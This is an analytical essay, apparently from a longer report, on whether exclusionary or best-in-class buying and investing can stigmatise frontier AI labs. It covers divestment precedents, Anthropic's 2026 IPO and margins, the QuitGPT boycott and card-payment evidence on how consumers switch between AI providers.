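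Few companies changed enough to be readmitted. In *The stock market and corporate consequences of ethical exclusions*, Berle, He and Ødegaard (2025) found that the fund had revoked 14% of its exclusions. Companies with low ESG scores were more likely to return, perhaps because they had more room to improve. The low rate is less surprising for exclusions based on products than for those based on conduct, because a cigarette maker can return only if it stops making cigarettes.

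Excluded companies' shares earned about 5% a year more than standard measures of risk would predict, and this extra return disappeared after the fund readmitted the companies. If the extra return reflected the companies' cost of capital, they had a strong financial reason to reform, and Berle and colleagues found it puzzling that so few did. They found no lasting fall in share prices when the fund sold its shares or announced an exclusion, so the fund alone probably didn't cause the extra return. Al Ayoubi and Enjolras (2021) did find a permanent fall after exclusions for breaking ethical norms, which they interpret as a response to the fund's signal.

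*Are exclusions by large public investors effective*, a study of 156 excluded companies by Chowdhury, Otchere and Uddin, is more favourable to exclusion. It found that the companies' carbon ratios fell after exclusion, while their ESG scores, capital investment and research spending rose. The changes were larger after 2015 and in countries where people were more aware of climate risks.

The two studies measure different things, so both can be right. A cigarette maker that installs solar panels lowers its emissions but stays on the list. The larger changes after 2015 might show that stigma works best when the public already cares. They might also reflect new climate policies that would have changed these companies anyway, although Chowdhury and colleagues controlled for differences between industries.

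### What case histories can't show

People usually join a campaign when opinion is already turning against its target. The same change in opinion can produce a law, so a law may follow a campaign that didn't cause it. Cojoianu and colleagues' comparison of 33 countries is better evidence than a single history, but it has the same problem if public concern varies between countries.

Another problem is that people forget failed campaigns. Suppose activists start 30 campaigns, and governments restrict ten of the targeted industries for unrelated reasons. If historians remember those ten campaigns and only two of the others, ten of the 12 remembered campaigns (83%) will seem to have succeeded, even though none made a difference.

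Ansar and colleagues tried to avoid this by including every earlier campaign they could find. They report that almost all of them succeeded in lobbying for restrictive laws, but their summary of outcomes lists no indirect effects for four of the nine: biotechnology, gambling, nuclear power and pornography. They acknowledge that nine cases are few and that the data on some are poor.

A stronger test would compare similar cities or states where campaigns began at different times for accidental reasons, such as where an organiser lived. If laws followed sooner in the places with earlier campaigns, the case that stigma caused them would be more convincing.

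### Three conditions for stigmatising frontier AI

The campaigns suggest that stigma is more useful when people can identify the target, do without its products, and support a specific law.

| Target | What marks it out | Possible substitute | Law or policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business in South Africa | Operating in one country | Other markets | Limits on trade and loans |
| Tobacco | Making tobacco products | None that satisfies many smokers | Taxes and advertising bans |
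| Cluster munitions | Making one kind of weapon | Other weapons | Treaty ban |
| Fossil fuels | Producing coal, oil or gas | Renewable energy, for many uses | Carbon tax or drilling limits |
| Frontier AI | Training the most capable models | Smaller models, ordinary software or staff, for some work | Mandatory testing or limits on training |

It is harder to decide which companies to exclude for frontier AI than for cigarettes. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly develop and sell AI, but Google's main business is advertising, and other large technology companies sell access to labs' models. Norway's fund first excluded companies that based more than 30% of their business on coal, then added absolute limits in 2019 to cover large producers with many other activities. A similar 30% rule for AI might exclude Anthropic but not Google.

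Campaigners could instead draw the line by the amount of computing used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumed that a model posed systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. But customers can't tell from a product how much computing its training took. Campaigners can avoid this by naming a single product, as the 2026 campaign against ChatGPT did, but that stigmatises one supplier instead of the industry.

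Whether a substitute is tolerable depends on the work. An organisation that uses AI to sort invoices may do well with conventional software, but one whose programmers rely on frontier models all day would lose much more by switching. As more businesses build these models into everyday work, refusing them becomes harder, and more of the people whose disapproval a campaign needs are customers themselves.

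Governments can suspend ethical exclusions when they become expensive, as Norway did in November 2025. Its parliament voted 85 to 17 to pause new exclusions while it reviewed the rules, according to European Pensions' *Norway's parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*. Bloomberg's *Norway Suspends Wealth Fund Ethics Rules to Shield Big Tech* (2025) reports that the pause let the fund keep its stakes in companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The old rules could have forced it to sell those stakes because of the companies' links with Israel's war in Gaza.

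In *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing*, critics at the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights thought the government also feared future exclusions over social media and AI. They objected that a large enough company now seemed safe from divestment whatever it did. A small AI buyer has far less money at stake than Norway, but it may also drop its rule once the rule excludes something it needs.

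Campaigners could support several proposed laws, from compulsory outside testing to the ban on developing superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute asks labs to endorse in its index. These proposals need different kinds of stigma. Disapproval of careless labs would help pass a law requiring every lab to match the best one's testing. The safest lab might support such a law, since its rivals would have to pay for the same testing. A ban on training more capable models would require people to disapprove of the safest lab too, which buying from that lab does nothing to encourage.

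Many American municipalities have restricted data centres, which suggests that limits on AI can be popular. But a council may reject a data centre because of its noise or its water and electricity use, without having a view on how labs should test their models. Campaigners would still have to turn that opposition into support for rules about frontier training.

### Whether buying from the leader makes the industry respectable

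When a university or hospital announces a contract with the safest lab, people may conclude that frontier AI is an ordinary product with good and bad suppliers. That conclusion is harmful if no lab should be building frontier AI. The customer's approval then protects the whole industry, because defenders can point to one responsible company whenever anyone proposes to stop the industry.

In 1977 Leon Sullivan, a Philadelphia minister on the board of General Motors, published a code that required American companies in South Africa to treat workers of all races equally. Consultants graded the companies that signed it, and some universities applied what was in effect a best-in-class screen, keeping shares only in companies that followed the code. Critics said the code made doing business under apartheid respectable. In 1987 Sullivan decided that the code had failed to end apartheid and called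 on the companies to leave South Africa.

The code could improve a factory, but a company that followed it fully still operated under apartheid and paid taxes to the government. This precedent is less of a concern for a buyer who thinks better testing would make frontier AI acceptable than for one who objects to the training itself.

Refusing to deal with a company can also mean losing influence over it. Shareholder activists quoted by Gas Outlook in *Viral divestment pledges tank gas, oil major shares* warn that divestment takes power away from responsible investors. Ansar and colleagues likewise note that whoever buys the shares may put less pressure on the company, and they advise investors to try negotiating first. A customer who leaves an AI lab also gives up the chance to make better testing a condition of renewal, though this matters only if the customer would have set that condition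 and the lab would have listened.

The committee reviewing Norway's rules reached a similar view in October 2026. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) reports that the committee wants the bank to try to influence companies first and exclude them if that fails. The committee would keep the exclusion list and the reasons public. It would also let the fund invest again in some companies that make nuclear weapons for Norway's allies, partly because the security situation has worsened. Critics reacted furiously, according to Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). If the government accepts the proposal, companies will return to the fund without having reformed, because Norway's view of their weapons has changed.

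An organisation that refuses AI may also be ignored. The president of Brown University declined to divest from fossil fuels because its holdings were too small to matter, and an organisation with $1 million to spend on AI could say the same of its budget. Campaigners answer that the refuser's reputation matters more than the sum. Platform London's *Divestment and ending arts sponsorship both tools of oil company stigmatisation* treats museums that drop oil sponsors as part of the same effort as divestment, although the money means little to an oil company. By that standard, a respected medical charity could do more by publicly refusing a small AI contract than an unknown firm could by refusing a large one. A quiet refusal would create no stigma, because outsiders couldn't tell it from a lack of interest in AI.

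The two strategies can also help each other. If some well-known organisations refuse all frontier labs, a customer who insists on outside testing will look moderate, as carbon-tax supporters did next to McKibben. But the refusers could also discredit more cautious critics, especially if they condemn everyone who uses AI. The refusers would probably have more influence if insurers, auditors and security officials could restate their objection as a risk to be managed, as investors did with stranded assets.

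## What a customer's payment does for an AI lab, and how buyers have moved

A boycott can take revenue directly from a company, which is why Edmans and colleagues call the comparison with divestment "a false analogy". How much an AI lab gains from an organisation's $1 million depends on the cost of serving that organisation and on who would have bought the same service instead.

### Shares, loans and payments

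| | Does the money reach the company? | Does it carry a vote? | Who can replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing shares | No, it goes to the seller | Usually | Any other investor |
| Newly issued shares | Yes | Usually | Any other investor in the offering |
| Loan | Yes, but the company must repay it | No | Another lender, or investors who buy new shares |
| Customer's payment | Yes, in return for a service | No | Another customer, if the company can find one |

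In Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026, the company sold new shares and some of its shareholders sold existing ones, for a total of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Anthropic (2026) put the total at about $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion before fees. An investor who spent $1 million in the offering therefore supplied Anthropic with about $979,000, and the rest went to the selling shareholders. When trading opened on November 19 at $111.50, buyers paid other investors and Anthropic received nothing.

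An ethical fund that stayed out of Anthropic's public offering would still have made little difference, because demand was so high that someone else would almost certainly have bought its shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, proposed offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78. A day later Anthropic (2026) raised this to 980 million shares at $83, worth $81.3 billion, and the banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares ended their first day 17% above the offering price.

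The banks that managed the sale showed no sign of treating frontier AI like coal. They included Barclays and MUFG, which both restrict lending to coal projects.

The votes attached to Anthropic's shares give investors little control. Each share on public sale has one vote, but the seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies paid a further $26.0 billion for shares with no votes.

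According to Edmans and colleagues, the investment firm Engine No. 1 had to spend $30 million on its campaign to elect three climate-friendly directors at Exxon. No such campaign could succeed at Anthropic without the support of the founders or the trust. Broccardo and colleagues found voting more powerful than boycotts, but a customer of Anthropic therefore loses little by having no vote. A large customer may have more influence than a shareholder, since it can make a safety measure a condition of its contract.

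### What a million dollars adds

The money a lab gains from one buyer, and can spend on research or anything else, is roughly

funds gained = payment × margin × (1 − replaced share)

The margin is the fraction of the payment left after the lab covers the cost of serving the customer. The replaced share is the fraction of the payment that other customers would have supplied if this buyer had stayed away. Assuming, for illustration, a margin of 0.5 and a replaced share of 0.5, the lab gains $250,000 from a $1 million payment.

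Anthropic's accounts offer a rough check on the margin. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which left about 52 cents of each dollar. If some of that computing went into training new models, the margin on serving customers was higher. Customer support and similar costs would lower it. Before Anthropic published its accounts, the financial data firm PitchBook (2026) estimated a margin of about 44% for that quarter. At 44%, the lab in the example would gain $220,000.

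The operating margin is a less suitable measure because it is what remains after research costs, and research is one of the things the buyer's money may pay for. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports a margin of only 15% for that quarter, even excluding share-based pay and charitable donations.

The $250,000 is about 0.0003% of the $91.6 billion that Anthropic raised in the IPO. The company would need more than 360,000 such contracts to gain as much. Investors supply that money once, but a customer may pay every year. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16,956 million. At that rate, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year, 68,000 times what the organisation spends.

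Even so, few customers spend as much as the organisation does. Rijo reports that just over 1,900 Anthropic customers each brought in more than $1 million in the year to September, and about 250 brought in more than $10 million. In the earlier example, a lab needed 125 buyers with $1 million contracts to cover a safety measure costing $50 million a year. That is about one in 15 of those 1,900 customers, which is a lot to organise but not an absurd number.

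The biggest customers matter far more. Anthropic's top five supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). That averages about $1.7 billion each. Persuading one of them to demand outside testing would achieve more than recruiting a thousand organisations each spending $1 million.

Revenue also affects how much a lab can raise from investors, an effect the formula leaves out. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. If investors applied the same multiple to the extra $500,000 of revenue that the organisation brings after replacement, the company would be worth $11 million more. Selling 8% of the company, roughly the portion it sold in November, would then raise almost $900,000 more.

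That estimate is probably too high for a single contract. Investors pay 22 times revenue because they expect rapid growth, and one customer who can leave next year is little evidence of it. But if customers visibly left a lab just before a share sale, investors could lower their expectations, which might cost the lab much more than the lost margin. The formula also leaves out the usage data a lab collects and any growth of the whole market. The University of Maryland's Smith School describes app-store research in which such growth coincided with major product launches.

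### What the lab does with the money

Under the impact elasticity argument, a buyer should look for a lab whose safety work is short of money. Anthropic doesn't look like one. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the IPO. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) calculated that the company still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Anthropic is unlikely to need another $250,000 from a customer to do more safety research.

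The company still depends on its customers because it has about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

A buyer can choose which lab to pay but not which project the money funds. Mowshowitz described Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and concluded from the prospectus that the company wouldn't slow down on its own. A month later, Anthropic did postpone a training run without waiting for its rivals, though only by about six weeks. If a buyer's main fear is the automation of AI research, paying the leading lab supports that work along with the lab's safety research.

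### When computing is scarce

How much a lab loses when a customer stops paying depends largely on whether it has spare computing capacity. If it has none and other customers are waiting, it can sell the same computing time to one of them and lose almost nothing. If it can rent more capacity, no one is waiting to replace the customer, but the lab was keeping less of each payment because the extra capacity is expensive. If it has already paid for capacity that would otherwise sit idle, serving one more customer costs very little, so the lab loses nearly the whole payment.

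| Situation | Margin | Replaced share | Lab's gain from $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 0.5 | 50% | $250,000 |
| No spare computing, customers waiting | 0.5 | 95% | $25,000 |
| Lab rents more computing at a high price | 0.2 | 0% | $200,000 |
| Lab has paid for computing that stands idle | 0.9 | 10% | $810,000 |

These values are illustrative too, but they show that the same contract could be worth 30 times as much to a lab with idle computers as to one with a queue of customers.

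Anthropic rented more computing in the third quarter of 2026. It used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than computing under its multi-year contracts. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because of that expense and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

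Anthropic was also offering contract discounts and price cuts on new models, which Nolan reports reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. A company that could instantly replace every customer would have less reason to offer them, so a replaced share of 95% seems too high for that period. But a departing customer would have let Anthropic rent less of its most expensive computing, so the lost profit would have been smaller than an estimate based on the average margin.

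Losing customers could hurt Anthropic more in a few years. Tully counts seven computing contracts worth $630 billion, and 70% of that value can't be cancelled. If demand is lower than Anthropic expects, it will have to pay for the computers even if they sit unused. Each lost customer would then cost it nearly all the money that customer would have paid. A boycott could therefore do serious damage when there is a glut of computing, even if it barely affects a lab during a shortage. A promise to buy from a lab if it improved its testing would also be worth more.

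### Switching labs and leaving the industry

Suppose the organisation judges Lab A the safest, and a $1 million contract is worth $250,000 to either Lab A or Lab B after costs and replacement. The effect of each strategy depends on which lab the organisation would have chosen on price and quality alone.

| Lab it would otherwise use | Best-in-class screening | Exclusionary screening |
|---|---|---|
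| Lab A | No change | A has $250,000 less |
| Lab B | A has $250,000 more and B has $250,000 less | B has $250,000 less |

Switching from Lab B to Lab A leaves the labs' combined revenue unchanged, so it doesn't help a buyer who wants the whole industry to have less money for training more capable models. Exclusion does help, because it reduces the total. But a buyer who cares about which lab leads gets twice as much from switching as from exclusion, because switching changes the gap between the labs' revenues by $500,000. If the organisation was going to use Lab A anyway, exclusion takes money from the lab it trusts most and none from Lab B.

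The total can change if one lab has more spare computing capacity than the other. If A has customers waiting and B has idle machines, the values in the previous table imply that switching from B to A gives A $25,000 and costs B $810,000. The industry then loses almost as much as it would under exclusion. However, if A turns away another customer to serve the organisation, that customer may go to B and make up the loss.

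Paying one lab also means paying some of its competitors. Anthropic buys computing from Google, to which it has committed about $121.3 billion, and from SpaceX, which owns xAI. Both run frontier labs, and xAI received an F in the Future of Life Institute's index. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it for users. A customer can avoid the marketplaces by buying from Anthropic directly, but cannot choose whose computers run the model.

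OpenAI's spending was even more concentrated. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts, puts the company's 2025 costs at $34 billion and its revenue at $13.07 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. Revenue covered only 38% of costs, so investors mattered more to OpenAI's survival that year than customers did.

### The QuitGPT campaign

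Early in 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using OpenAI's chatbot. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, a loose coalition of activists started it after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. The campaign later also objected to OpenAI's deals with federal agencies.

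Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reports that the organisers told users to cancel their subscriptions, delete the app and move to other chatbots. This is selective switching, and the industry as a whole may keep all its customers. The complaints concerned political donations and government contracts, so this wasn't best-in-class screening for safety. Someone who left OpenAI over these issues could have moved to a lab with a worse safety record.

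The campaign grew after Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and OpenAI made its own military deal. By early March, the organisers claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, according to *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026). TechRadar had earlier reported 17,000 signed pledges from people who said they had cancelled or would cancel.

The larger totals are hard to interpret. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports a claim that 2.5 million people had taken part, but that includes people who only shared news of the boycott on social media. Even if all of them had left, they would have been about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. *Raving Against the Machine* later put cancellations alone at more than four million but doesn't explain how they were counted.

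The revenue at stake depends on which count is right. If 17,000 people each stopped paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose about $4 million a year, which is less than one large business contract. If four million did, it would lose $960 million a year, or about 7% of its 2025 revenue. None of the campaign's counts separates paying subscribers from people with free accounts, whose departure costs OpenAI no subscription revenue.

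The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT*, an article supporting the campaign, argues that great boycotts worked because switching brands was easy enough for anyone. Easy switching helps a boycott recruit people, but the company also needs to know how to win them back. OpenAI could end a government contract, but it couldn't undo a donation its president had already made.

Another campaign that winter, Resist and Unsubscribe, covered more companies. Scott Galloway, who co-hosts a technology podcast, asked people to cancel subscriptions or delete apps from ten consumer technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Fortune (2026) describes the campaign's aim as putting pressure on companies with influence over President Trump. Galloway called for a temporary pullback in spending, so this wasn't a lasting exclusion of the industry either.

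### What card payments reveal about switching

Card records are better evidence of what customers do than campaigners' counts. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) identified payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in records of 114 billion credit and debit card transactions by 174 million American consumers from January 2021 to April 2026. The records include the date, the amount and an anonymous customer identifier, so the researchers could follow people as they subscribed, cancelled or switched providers.

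In April 2026, only 2.9% of consumers paid any of the four providers. OpenAI had 2.4% and Anthropic 0.5%, and some people paid more than one provider. Nearly all subscribers had basic plans costing $30 a month or less.

Depending on the provider, only 20% to 45% of customers were still subscribing a year later, a lower rate than for many other subscription products. Most customers would therefore leave within a year even without a boycott.

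Turnover this high makes QuitGPT's effect difficult to detect. If 2.4% of the roughly 260 million American adults pay for an OpenAI product, that is about six million people. At the retention rates Egan and colleagues found, between 3.3 million and 4.8 million of them would leave in an ordinary year. So even an accurate count of four million cancellations wouldn't show that the campaign had caused them. OpenAI would also have difficulty working out why its customers had left, unless they told it.

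Egan and colleagues found that switching rises around major releases of new models. This is evidence that many customers follow quality, but it doesn't rule out a separate effect of ethical disputes. The data cover QuitGPT's busiest weeks, and Anthropic's share of consumers had been growing in the months before April, which either the dispute or better models could explain. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare how many people left OpenAI after the donations and the Pentagon deal became public with how many left in weeks with neither political news nor a new model. They could also check whether those people paid another lab, gave up paid AI or came back within a few months.

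The researchers also used a demand model to estimate how much consumers value each service. They found that preferences for a particular provider are much weaker than preferences for AI in general. Someone who values OpenAI's product tends to value Anthropic's too, and people increasingly treat the two as substitutes. For a typical subscriber, then, moving to the safest lab is a small sacrifice compared with giving up all the labs. This is a practical advantage of best-in-class screening, and it may be why QuitGPT recommended other chatbots.

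Egan and colleagues describe consumers as highly sensitive to price, so a lab that loses some customers to a boycott may be able to attract others with a small discount. In the boycott example from Broccardo and colleagues, 20% of consumers took part and 12 of 100 companies became clean. If other customers needed a price cut only two-fifths as large to take the boycotters' place, the same boycott would change no companies.

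A consumer boycott would also affect the labs unequally. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumers supplied about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 but only about 20% of Anthropic's. If each lab lost 5% of its consumer revenue, OpenAI's total revenue would fall by about 3% and Anthropic's by about 1%.

The card data leave out organisations with $1 million contracts, which are in a different market. Such an organisation may have built software around one lab's model, and moving that software to another could take months. Anthropic reported that its net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. That figure combines customers who left with those who bought more, so it doesn't show how many switched. But it does suggest that a business customer who stays can be worth far more to a lab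 than its first contract.

### Investors who chose one lab

Three American charitable investors made something close to a best-in-class choice in 2024. The Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation together bought 250,000 Anthropic shares for $7.5 million. Ellmen reports that they thought Anthropic's mission fitted their own and saw the company as a break from an industry that cared only about profit. Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' interests against its public purpose.

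The purchase was part of a larger auction of Anthropic's shares. If existing shareholders sold the shares, Anthropic received none of the $7.5 million, and a customer who spent $1 million on its models that year did more for its finances. The foundations may still have given the company some respectability, since other investors could cite them as evidence that owning a frontier lab was compatible with charitable aims.

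Ellmen cites a report that the shares have since risen about fiftyfold, which would make them worth around $375 million. If the foundations had excluded every frontier lab, they would have given up most of that money and the grants it could fund. In the argument over AI shares, Todd worried about both losing returns like these and the conflict of interest that the foundations now have.

By October 2026, Ellmen was asking whether responsible investors should hold AI companies at all and, if so, which ones. Public opinion had turned against data centres. In polling for *Heatmap*, a climate news platform, Americans were almost evenly divided in August 2025 over whether they would accept one in their community. A year later, 75% opposed one and 15% supported it. Ellmen also mentions rising carbon emissions, job losses, social media addiction and doubts about whether people can control AI.

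These concerns call for different screens. A fund worried about emissions might compare how much energy each lab uses and how it generates its electricity. A fund worried about whether anyone can control advanced AI would have less reason to choose among the labs, since the lab that does best on energy might be training the most capable model. Anthropic had both a reputation for safety and a "high risk" label from ESG analysts, so even a fund that wanted the best lab would have to decide which assessment mattered to it.

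Until November 2026, most sustainable funds didn't have to decide whether to own Anthropic. They buy only publicly traded companies, and Anthropic was private, so they could avoid owning it directly without adopting any rule on AI. Now that anyone can buy the shares, a fund that leaves them out may have to explain that decision to its clients.

A fund that excludes frontier labs would also have to decide whether to exclude their owners and suppliers. Google runs a frontier lab, sells computing to Anthropic and bought some of Anthropic's non-voting shares in November. Microsoft and Nvidia also bought non-voting shares in Anthropic. If the fund excludes Anthropic but keeps all three companies, it still owns a small part of Anthropic through them. If it excludes them too, it gives up some of the largest companies on the market, and its returns may differ greatly from those of an ordinary fund.

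Funds that copy a stock index have less choice. Anthropic wasn't in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, when its shares began trading. If it joins, funds that track the index will have to buy its shares whatever their managers think of AI, and investors who object will need to find a different fund.
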